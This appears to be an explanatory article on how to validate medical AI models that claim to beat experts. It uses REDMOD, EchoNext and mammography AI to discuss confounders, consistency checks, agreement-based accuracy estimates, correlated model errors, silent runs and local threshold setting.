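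Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a scan is flagged. Another scan in six months would be a modest burden for 1,871 healthy people, but an invasive procedure would be a serious one. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that doctors have no agreed next step for a flagged scan, whereas mammography has standard follow-up imaging for doubtful findings.

Hunsaker and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against screening people who have no symptoms and are not known to be at high risk, partly because of false alarms. REDMOD's developers therefore propose using it in high-risk groups, such as people with newly diagnosed diabetes.

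A higher threshold would reduce false positives but also lower sensitivity. Even if REDMOD kept its sensitivity of 73%, it would need a specificity of 97% for one flag in five to be right at 1% prevalence. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* reports that PANDA, a model for CT scans taken without contrast dye, reached 99.9% specificity in a retrospective evaluation of 20,530 consecutive patients. But PANDA looks for existing lesions, which is probably easier than REDMOD's task.

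### What else the texture could reflect

BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* describes the people who later developed cancer and the controls as matched by age, but gives their average ages as 69 and 64. The pancreas tends to shrink and gain fat with age, so its texture could reveal how old a person is.

The developers could test for this by measuring how well age alone separates the two groups. If ages in each group have a standard deviation of about 11 years, a five-year gap gives age alone an AUROC of about 0.63. Age would explain some but not all of REDMOD's performance. The useful figure is how much REDMOD adds to a prediction based on age, sex and other facts already in the patient's record.

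Diabetes is a harder problem. *Accurate screening of patients with diabetes based on physical examination* describes a model that identifies people with diabetes from laboratory results and the texture of the pancreas on CT. REDMOD could be detecting some of the same texture. That signal would have some value, because new diabetes can be an early effect of pancreatic cancer. But the developers want to use REDMOD on people with newly diagnosed diabetes. Any accuracy that comes from distinguishing people with diabetes from people without it will disappear in that group, because everyone in it has diabetes.

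A study's choice of controls can create a difference between groups that inflates a model's accuracy. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports excluding people with diabetes from the control group but lists no such exclusion for people who later developed cancer. The model could therefore have gained accuracy by recognizing diabetes.

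The scanner can also affect texture, especially the fine detail that wavelet filters bring out. The diabetes researchers found lower accuracy at one hospital and suspected that scanners from a different manufacturer were the cause. *AI applied to prediagnostic CTs may help diagnose pancreatic cancer*, by Dangor, reports that the Mayo Clinic team tested its 2022 model with different scanners, scanning protocols and levels of image noise and found that these had no effect. That is reassuring about the 2022 model but may not apply to REDMOD, whose features were selected from a list of 968 rather than 88.

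### Whether the signal grows

A tumor grows, so a model that detects it should do better on scans taken closer to diagnosis. A fixed trait, such as an unusual pancreas that someone has had since birth, would be just as easy to detect three years before diagnosis as three months before.

REDMOD's sensitivity changed little with lead time. It was 75% on scans taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 75% at 12 to 24 months and 68% at more than 24 months. The radiologists found 23% of the cancers on the earliest scans, compared with 38.9% overall. REDMOD's advantage was largest on the earliest scans because the radiologists did worse on them, and news reports emphasized this nearly threefold difference.

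The nearly flat trend is compatible with a fixed trait, but the test set has too few patients to draw a conclusion. If its cancers were spread over time like those in the full study, only about 16 scans were taken more than two years before diagnosis. The 95% interval for REDMOD's sensitivity on those scans would run from roughly 44% to 86%, so its true sensitivity could rise steeply as diagnosis approaches.

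Wang and colleagues looked further back and, using features of the pancreas alone, got an AUROC of 0.75 on scans taken six to ten years before diagnosis, 0.81 at three to six years and 0.83 at six months to three years. The rise suggests that some of the signal comes from developing cancer. But an AUROC of 0.75 that early suggests that the cancer and control groups also differed in some lasting way, perhaps in their underlying risk or in how the researchers chose them.

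Following the same people over several scans would be a better test than comparing different people at different times. Scores should rise in those who develop cancer and stay roughly level in those who don't. Aging could not produce that difference, because both groups age at the same rate.

REDMOD's developers have some repeat scans, but they used them to measure stability. When a patient was scanned again some months later, the model gave the same answer 90% to 92% of the time. This shows that random variation between scans has little effect on the model. The agreement is weak evidence that the model detects cancer, because a stable confounder would also produce it. Some agreement is also due to chance. If REDMOD flagged 19% of healthy people at random on each occasion, its two answers for a healthy person would match 69% of the time.

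### Where expert judgment stops helping

The usual safeguard for a medical AI is to have a doctor confirm each flag. Suppose a hospital screens the 10,000 people in the earlier example and acts on a REDMOD flag only when a radiologist also sees something suspicious. This review would remove most of the false alarms. But if the flag does not change what the radiologist sees, the hospital will find at most 39 cancers, the number the radiologists would have found without REDMOD.

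A flag could make radiologists look harder and find more, but it could also make them see signs that aren't there. Even without flags, the two radiologists in the 2022 study reported indirect signs of cancer in 7% and 18% of the controls, and the kappa for their agreement was only 0.3.

When a model disagrees with the recorded answer, developers often ask a panel of experts to reach a consensus on whether the record is wrong. This can improve the labels if the experts can see the disease. When experts can't see the cancer on a scan, a panel would tend to change correct labels to wrong ones, and agreement among its members would make those errors look more certain.

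**Judging whether a heat map is plausible.** Korfiatis and colleagues found that their model's heat maps overlapped the tumor on 350 of 360 scans with visible cancer, which is good evidence that the model used the right region on those scans. On a scan without a visible tumor, there is nothing to compare the map with. REDMOD analyzes only the pancreas, so its map could hardly highlight anything else. A map that looks reasonable because it highlights part of the pancreas therefore doesn't show that the model used the right part.

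Researchers can check the location of a model's signal against where the tumor later appears. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) reports that the team is investigating whether REDMOD's signal comes from the site of the eventual tumor. The researchers will need a baseline, because 64% of the cancers in the REDMOD study were in the head of the pancreas, the wide end next to the small intestine. A map that always marked the head would be right 64% of the time.

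Experts can often learn why a model fails by looking at the cases it got wrong, as with the PANORAMA false positives that turned out to be other serious diseases. They may not be able to do this with the 81 controls that REDMOD flagged, because most of those should look to a radiologist like the 349 it didn't flag.

Evaluators can still use the two groups' records to check whether the flagged controls were older, heavier or more often diabetic, or whether their scans came from a particular machine. They can also keep following both groups. If more of the flagged controls develop cancer in the fourth and fifth years, some of the apparent false alarms were early detections or signs of high risk.

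### Checks that do not depend on seeing the signal

Other steps keep their force because something besides an expert's view of the scan provides the answer. Each has a different blind spot.

| Step | Why it still works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | A diagnosis from tissue does not require anyone to see the cancer on the earlier scan | Whether the cancer was there at the time |
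| Locked external tests | Evaluators compare fixed scores with outcomes at hospitals that the developers did not use | A confounder that is present at every hospital |
| Confounder controls | They use recorded facts, such as age, diabetes and scanner type | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Scores that rise as diagnosis nears | A growing disease changes over time, while a fixed trait does not | Other conditions that also worsen before diagnosis |
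| Confirmation by an independent test | A different kind of measurement is unlikely to share the model's errors | Disease that is too early for either test |
| Trials | They measure patients' health, whatever the model is responding to | Why the model works, and so when it might stop working |

Several of these steps together are much more convincing than any one alone. A model that only detects age could pass an external test at every hospital, but it would not beat an age-only baseline. A model that detects some unrecorded trait might pass both tests, but if the trait is fixed, the model's scores would not rise as diagnosis approached.

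Confounder controls are weaker when experts can't see the signal. Researchers suspected the side markers on Covid-19 X-rays because they could see the markers highlighted. With REDMOD, researchers have to guess which recorded facts might be confounders, and they may miss the right one.

For REDMOD, independent confirmation could come from molecular imaging, which uses a tracer to show activity in cells, or from endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe into the digestive tract and can take a tissue sample. A sample containing cancer would confirm the model's flag, but a negative sample would be inconclusive, because the doctor may have sampled the wrong part of a normal-looking pancreas or the cancer may not have formed yet. Goenka expects a flag to lead to tests like these, and the planned AI-PACED study will follow people at high risk to see how many flags prove correct.

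### When another test gives the answer at once

The EchoNext model also detects disease better than experts can, but doctors can quickly check the cases it flags. It looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists weak pumping, thickened heart muscle, serious valve disease and fluid around the heart among the conditions this covers. An ECG does not show the heart's valves or chambers, but an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) does.

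The developers trained EchoNext on more than a million ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram, from more than 230,000 patients at eight hospitals. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports an AUROC of 0.852 on internal test data. In a comparison with cardiologists reading ECGs, EchoNext was 77% accurate and the cardiologists were 64% accurate, according to *AI's on Pulse Patrol* from The Loh Down on Science.

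When the cardiologists could see EchoNext's score, their accuracy rose only to 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. They would have done better by accepting the model's answer. This is direct evidence that expert review can lose much of a model's advantage when the experts cannot see the signal it uses.

| | REDMOD | EchoNext |
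|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | CT scan of the pancreas | ECG |
| What it is meant to find | Cancer that doctors have not yet diagnosed | Heart disease that is already present |
| What settles the answer | Years of follow-up, or tissue if it contains cancer | Echocardiogram |
| Wait for the answer | A median of 475 days for cancers, at least three years for controls | As little as a few days |

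The wait affects how quickly evaluators can learn whether the model works. Medical Dialogues describes a small pilot in which 73% of the people EchoNext rated as high risk had unrecognized structural heart disease. A hospital could repeat that test within weeks. If it instead used REDMOD to flag 100 people at a prevalence of 1%, it would expect about four cancers among them over the next three years, too few to show whether the model was performing as well as claimed.

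Quick confirmation also makes a shortcut less dangerous. If EchoNext flags someone mainly because of age, the echocardiogram will show a healthy heart and the patient will need no treatment. The shortcut can still cause harm by making EchoNext miss younger patients, because nobody will have a reason to order an echocardiogram for them.

The evidence for EchoNext still has the problem of selective labels. Otabor and colleagues tested a smaller version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients at another hospital, but all of them had doctors who had ordered an echocardiogram. The study accepted echocardiograms from up to a year after the ECG. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, point out that a late echocardiogram may show disease that developed after the ECG, the same ambiguity as in REDMOD's results. This ambiguity affects far fewer patients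 here, because the median interval was two days and about three quarters of patients had their echocardiogram within 15 days.

Evaluators can reduce the selection problem by offering echocardiograms to a random sample of people whom EchoNext did not flag. An echocardiogram is non-invasive, as Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* notes, so offering one is reasonable even if most people in the sample are healthy. Taking pancreatic tissue from people with normal scans and no flag would be much harder to justify.

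Researchers might eventually use molecular imaging to check REDMOD's predictions, as they use echocardiograms to check EchoNext's. They would first have to show that the imaging can detect pancreatic cancer before a mass is visible, which would again require tissue samples and later diagnoses.

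## Checks that need no correct answer

Evaluators have to wait years to learn which of REDMOD's flags were right. In the meantime, they can look for answers that contradict each other, ask specialists to rule out wrong answers, or study how often several imperfect judges agree.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Turning a photograph of a mole upside down does not change whether the mole is cancerous. If a model calls it harmless one way up and melanoma the other, one of those answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Researchers call comparing answers in this way a consistency check.

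*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such checks for models that outperform people. The method is to find inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then test whether the model's answers have the same relation. The correct answers may have to be equal, as with the mole, or one may have to be no larger than another. For example, Argentina cannot be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage.

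The first model tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Yet across 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find inconsistencies turned up as many as nine times more large ones than random sampling did. Leela still beats every human player despite these mistakes, so an inconsistency proves that a model made an error but not that experts would make fewer.

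Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts and bail decisions. They scored contradictions between forecasts on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. GPT-4 had contradictions above 0.2 on 11% of questions paired with their opposites, and on 59% of question sets that tested Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question reduced the rate for opposites to 3%, but the rate for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%. In the bail test, for 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5 refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

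### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance in a race that one of them must win. A bettor could sell the model two tickets for 60 cents each, one on each candidate, that pay $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1, whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this guaranteed profit to measure contradictions in ten checks.

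Models that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better, but this depended on the check. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradictions and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the check that paired each question with its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because stronger models both contradict themselves less and forecast better.

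Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question passes at least three of the ten checks. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that explains why. If bettors cannot make a guaranteed profit from a set of probabilities, some coherent set of beliefs could have produced it, but those beliefs may still be very inaccurate.

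*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most language models on two simple checks. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found contradictions in forecasts from GPT-5.1, even when it could search the news. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Moving the forecasts to the nearest set without contradictions improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but worsened the score by 4%. A model that the researchers trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without that reasoning, so most of the gain came from using the reasoning rather than from consistency alone.

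### Consistency checks on medical images

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built models that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles at least as well as dermatologists. They then rotated and flipped the photographs and changed the brightness and contrast, which led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. In one test set, 16 of 101 lesions received contradictory answers after such changes. Of the 79 lesions in that set with more than one photograph, 24 received contradictory answers across their unaltered photographs.

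The change must leave the diagnosis the same. A mirrored mammogram looks like the other breast, so its score should stay about the same. A mirrored abdominal CT scan puts the liver on the wrong side, which is rare in real patients, so a changed score would be weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary scans. Adding slight noise would be a fairer check for REDMOD, whose agreement on repeat scans was also a kind of consistency result.

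Contradictions between a model's answers give a minimum number of errors. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* compares a model's answers on two photographs of the cervix, taken at the same visit, for each of 920 women. For 23 women, the model rated one photograph normal and the other precancer or worse, so at least 23 of the 1,840 answers (1.3%) were wrong. The true number could be far higher, because the model could have given the same wrong answer for both of a woman's photographs.

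Small changes also tend to expose cases that were already borderline. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a change that barely moves a model's scores can reverse its answer only if the top scores were already close. The paper's theory predicts that, on clean images, checking for such reversals adds no information beyond the model's own confidence.

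A model can be consistent because it ignores the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then reworded the questions. One model, LLaVA-Rad, changed its answer to only 1.5% of the questions in one collection. Its answers to the other 98.5% stayed the same when the questions were reworded and also when the X-ray was removed. It was still right 83% of the time, because the correct answer to 81% of the questions was yes.

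Training for consistency can make this worse. On another collection, it cut the share of questions on which the model MedGemma changed its answer from 43% to 4%. But the share on which its answer was stable and also the same without the X-ray rose from 26% to 79%. The model may still have used the image for some of those answers, since a yes-or-no answer can easily be the same with and without it. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend always combining a consistency check with a test that removes the image.

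### Options that a specialist can rule out

A cardiologist may rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

Suppose each case has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each case, an evaluator picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has the correct answer. Otherwise, the evaluator can rule out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones because the specialist was picked at random.

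Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of the "no" cases in which the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, it never chooses that option. When it is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − *A* of cases, the chance that its wrong answer is the one ruled out is 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore:

*q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

With four options and *q* = 5%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. Yin and colleagues write an equivalent formula in terms of how often the model avoids the ruled-out option.

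The estimate depends on choosing the specialists at random. If specialists instead volunteered the options they could rule out most easily, they would tend to reject implausible ones that the model also avoids. Suppose the model is wrong in 15% of cases, and specialists rule out its wrong answer in only a tenth of those cases instead of a third. Then *q* is 1.5%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 95.5% when the true accuracy is 85%.

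A ruled-out option also gives less information than a correct answer. To reach the same precision, an evaluator needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many ruled-out options as correct answers, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is 3.4 times as many with four options and 85% accuracy, but 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5-nano, a small language model. On medical licensing questions, three estimates, each from 300 ruled-out options, averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. On a broader set of questions, the average was 77%, close to the 78% from the full key, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining ruled-out options with some correct answers gave steadier estimates.

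These experiments confirm the mathematics but do not test how well specialists rule out options, because the researchers generated the ruled-out options from answer keys. If a real specialist wrongly ruled out the correct answer, a model that chose it would look wrong. Any standard based on expert opinion has this problem. The method also cannot help validate REDMOD, which has only two options, cancer or no cancer. Ruling out one is the same as knowing the answer, and no specialist can do that from a normal-looking scan.

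### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Latent class models estimate the accuracy of several tests without data on who has the disease. They treat each person's true condition as a hidden, or latent, category and find the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree.

The classic method comes from the statisticians Hui and Walter. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* applies it to two blood tests and lists its assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in another, and each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The tests' errors must also be independent. Among those with the disease, a miss by one test must not change the chance of a miss by the other, and the same applies to false alarms among the healthy.

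If *p* is the prevalence, the share of people whom both tests flag is then:

Se₁ × Se₂ × *p* + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − *p*)

Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. Similar formulas give the shares that only the first test flags, that only the second flags, and that neither flags. Each population provides three independent shares, since the four must add up to 100%. Two populations therefore provide six equations for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

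Suppose two AI models read 1,000 scans at each of two hospitals, with these results:

| | Both flag | Only model 1 flags | Only model 2 flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 250 | 90 | 90 | 570 |
| Hospital B | 130 | 90 | 90 | 690 |

If the errors are independent and the models are better than guessing, the only solution is that both models have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 300 people at hospital A and 150 at hospital B have cancer.

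But the same counts would arise if both models had a sensitivity of only 70%, with 400 and 200 people with cancer. Both models would then have to miss the same 21% of cancers, instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent. At hospital A, they would both miss 84 cancers, and the method would count nearly all of these people as healthy. More scans would not show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly the same results.

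Tests often share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that they may measure the same substance in the blood or all miss mild disease. More elaborate models can account for this, but ideally the analyst should specify in advance which tests share errors, based on how the tests work. That is difficult when nobody knows what signal an AI model uses. The assumption that a test is equally accurate in both populations can also fail, as it did for the Swiss mammography program on different machines.

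Wrongly assuming independence is not always better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, although a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, concludes that it is much better. In the example above, treating model 2's answers as correct would put model 1's sensitivity at 74% at hospital A and 59% at hospital B. Both are closer to 70% than the latent class estimate of 90% is.

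### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

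Models that answer questions about images also share errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that pairs of such models chose the same wrong option on 64% to 74% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

Using judges from several companies may add little independent evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of *ρ*, then *k* judges are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.42, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise this above 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two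 Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges on another task.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not show which one.

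Some shared errors may come from hard questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about 38 questions in one dataset on which all 32 models disagreed with the human answer. Such errors still violate a latent class model's assumption of independence, because they cluster on the hard cases.

A model's agreement with the consensus can indicate its accuracy when most judges are usually correct. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. The models' agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with their true accuracy. But the models tended to answer "right", so on a chart where every symbol pointed right, they could agree and be correct without reading it.

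For a model claimed to beat experts, the cases that matter most may be those that every other judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key understated the accuracy of better models and overstated that of worse ones. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that when several AI agents search for relevant items, only outside judgments can reveal how much they all missed, unless assumptions are made about the agents. In medicine, those judgments could come from testing a random sample of people who were not flagged, as with EchoNext.

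### What these checks can reject

REDMOD's developers could add slight noise to their 493 test scans and score them again without waiting for new diagnoses. If many of the flags disappeared, the developers could reject the claim that the model works reliably on ordinary scans, where noise varies. If the flags stayed the same, REDMOD could still be detecting age or diabetes instead of cancer, and a second model trained on the same patients could flag the same scans for the same reason.

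## Running the model on new cases before anyone acts on it

In a silent run, a hospital runs a model on new cases as they arrive but hides the model's answers from everyone who makes decisions about patients. Evaluators fix the model's version and threshold beforehand, a computer records the time of each answer, and patients receive their usual care. The evaluators compare the answers with the patients' outcomes as they become known.

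When researchers test a model on archived cases, the outcomes already exist. The researchers can drop awkward patients, change the threshold or switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results. In a silent run, timestamps prove that each answer came before the outcome, and the records show any later change to the threshold.

A silent run also tests the model on the hospital's current machines, software and patients. Results from elsewhere are a poor guide to how well it will perform there. Across 14 studies of mammography AI, Ciurescu and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.89, but they expected the AUROC in a new program to fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96.

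### Images that never reach the model

An archive contains only the cases that somebody managed to collect. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study that ran a commercial program called Mia alongside routine breast screening in Grampian, Scotland. Of the 17,421 women who attended, 4,992 had mammograms that never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the session on the hospital's system after 30 minutes of inactivity. Mia could not read another 1,260 examinations, which fell outside its intended use. The researchers obtained results for 10,889 women, or 63% of those who attended.

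The lost images probably did not bias the accuracy results, because radiologists found cancer at nearly the same rate whether or not a woman's images reached the AI. But a hospital that relied on Mia as its second reader would have had to find human second readers for thousands of women at short notice. Testing Mia on archived images could not have revealed the coding error.

### Google's mammography model on archived cases

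In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on both archived and new cases. They first ran it on archived mammograms from 115,973 women at five services of the UK's National Health Service, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. Two experts had read each mammogram at the time, and the researchers compared the AI with the first of them.

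| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Share of women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look low because the follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Routine screening had found only 876 of the 2,001 cancers. Another 336 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found the other 789. When the researchers counted only the first 876, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%.

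The AI had significantly higher sensitivity than the first reader, and its specificity was within the study's non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. It flagged about 208 more cancers and raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms, or about five for each extra cancer. The AI did best on women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammogram for the reader to compare. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, while flagging slightly more cancers.

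The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those, so counting all of them as detections may overstate its performance.

The archive also differed from the screening population because the researchers had adjusted who was in it. To make sure that women counted as healthy really were, they replaced most of those who had no later mammogram with women who did. They also added interval cancers to match each service's known rate. Both steps improve the reference standard, but Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the first may have removed women who find it hard to attend regularly.

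### The same model on new cases

The silent run covered 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024, at 12 sites belonging to two London services that had also supplied archived cases. The AI typically returned its answer 18 minutes after the scan, while the first reader took about two days.

The researchers had set a threshold for each service using historical data. After about two weeks they had no outcomes to check the thresholds against, so they looked at how many women the AI would have recalled.

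| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI recalled one percentage point more women than the first readers in the archive, but at least seven points more on the new cases. At the new rates, it would have recalled about 440 of the 3,678 women screened under the original thresholds, compared with about 175 for the first readers.

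The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. Its AUROC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms when the researchers used the same short follow-up for both. But its scores had risen overall, which pushed many more healthy women over the threshold.

Kelly and colleagues blame the roughly eight years between the mammograms used to set the thresholds and the new ones. The services had brought in a newer X-ray machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. First readers had also become more reluctant to recall women, which accounts for part of the difference between these readers and the AI, and the mix of patients varied from week to week. Kelly and colleagues do not estimate how much each factor contributed.

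In the archive, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. This difference was a warning, but the newer machine supplied only 4% of the archived mammograms, so it barely affected the overall result. By the time of the silent run, it mattered much more.

The researchers' rule for resetting the threshold was that the AI should recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and that the predicted number of cases going to arbitration should stay below 2.5 times the usual number. Service 1 met the recall target after the reset, but at service 2 the AI's recall rate was still more than five percentage points above the first reader's, so one adjustment was not enough there. The run ended after about eight weeks.

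### What a short silent run cannot show

Within three months of the scans, doctors had diagnosed 73 cancers among the 9,266 women. They found these cancers because human readers had recalled those patients. Because of this verification bias, a silent run with short follow-up cannot show that a model beats double reading. To show that, evaluators have to wait for interval cancers and the next screening round, which in the UK comes three years later.

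GEMINI avoided part of the wait by using the AI's output once the routine decision was final. Human readers then re-examined the 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged and double reading had not. They recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. This design keeps the AI from influencing the routine readings while checking some of its extra flags. It would help much less with a model like REDMOD, because readers cannot see the signal it detects.

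### A threshold that recalled half the women

The Grampian service already knew that a vendor's threshold could recall far too many women. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), by many of the GEMINI researchers, tested an earlier version of Mia on the service's archived mammograms from 2016 to 2019. The AI's AUROC on the full archive was 0.95, but on a test set of 45,444 mammograms, the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of the women. The AI flagged 298 of the 303 cancers found at screening, but about 99 of every 100 women it flagged did not have a cancer found at screening.

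All five of Grampian's machines were Selenia Dimensions, which also raised the scores of Google's AI. The vendor had calibrated Mia on several machines, including the older Selenia, but nobody had evaluated it on the Dimensions. Both companies' programs had trouble with this machine, while the human readers did not.

The vendor used some of the local mammograms to set a new threshold. When the researchers plotted the AI program's recall rate by month, they saw it jump on four of the machines, each on a different date, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The first reader's recall rate hardly changed. The AI program had stayed the same, but information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machines' software.

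The vendor then set separate thresholds for mammograms taken before and after the upgrade, which lowered the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%. That was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, and the UK standard for double reading is below 9%. However, the AI flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, while the first reader flagged 86.1%.

Because the mammograms came from an archive, no woman was recalled unnecessarily. In live use, the upgrade could have immediately tripled the AI's recalls. Sorting an archive by date can reveal the effect of a past upgrade, but detecting the effects of future upgrades requires continued monitoring.

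### Setting a local threshold

A hospital can set its own threshold in five steps.

1. Choose the target before looking at any scores. It might be the recall rate that the clinics can handle, or the lowest acceptable sensitivity.
2. Collect recent, consecutive cases from the machines and software now in use, and run the locked model on them.
3. Compare the scores between machines, software versions and months. If one group has clearly higher or lower scores, find out why and consider giving it a separate threshold.
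4. Find the threshold that meets the target. For a recall rate of 5% on 10,000 cases, sort the scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the 500th. For a sensitivity of 90% on 200 cancers, sort only the cancers' scores and set it at the 180th.
5. Lock the new threshold and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

The target used to set the threshold affects how many women are recalled. In Grampian, the vendor chose the threshold that minimized |TPR − 1 + FPR|, where TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is the false-alarm rate. Since 1 − FPR is the specificity, this rule finds the point where sensitivity and specificity are most nearly equal. For a model with an AUROC of 0.95, both are around 90% at that point, so the model will flag about one healthy woman in ten. Healthy women outnumber those with cancer by more than 100 to one in screening, so a recall rate well above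 9% was predictable. A target based on the recall rate would have avoided this but would also have missed more cancers.

#### How many cases it takes

A hospital can measure the recall rate quickly because the calculation doesn't require diagnoses. With 10,000 cases and a recall rate of 5%, the 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%. With 1,000 cases it runs from 3.6% to 6.4%, which is still narrow enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 12%. But the recall rate doesn't measure how many cancers are missed.

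Measuring sensitivity takes far longer. The Grampian researchers calculated that they needed 264 cancers to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. At the local rate of eight cancers found per 1,000 women screened, they would need about 33,000 mammograms, or nearly two years of screening. The vendor ended up with 118 cancers for the threshold before the upgrade and 97 for the threshold after it.

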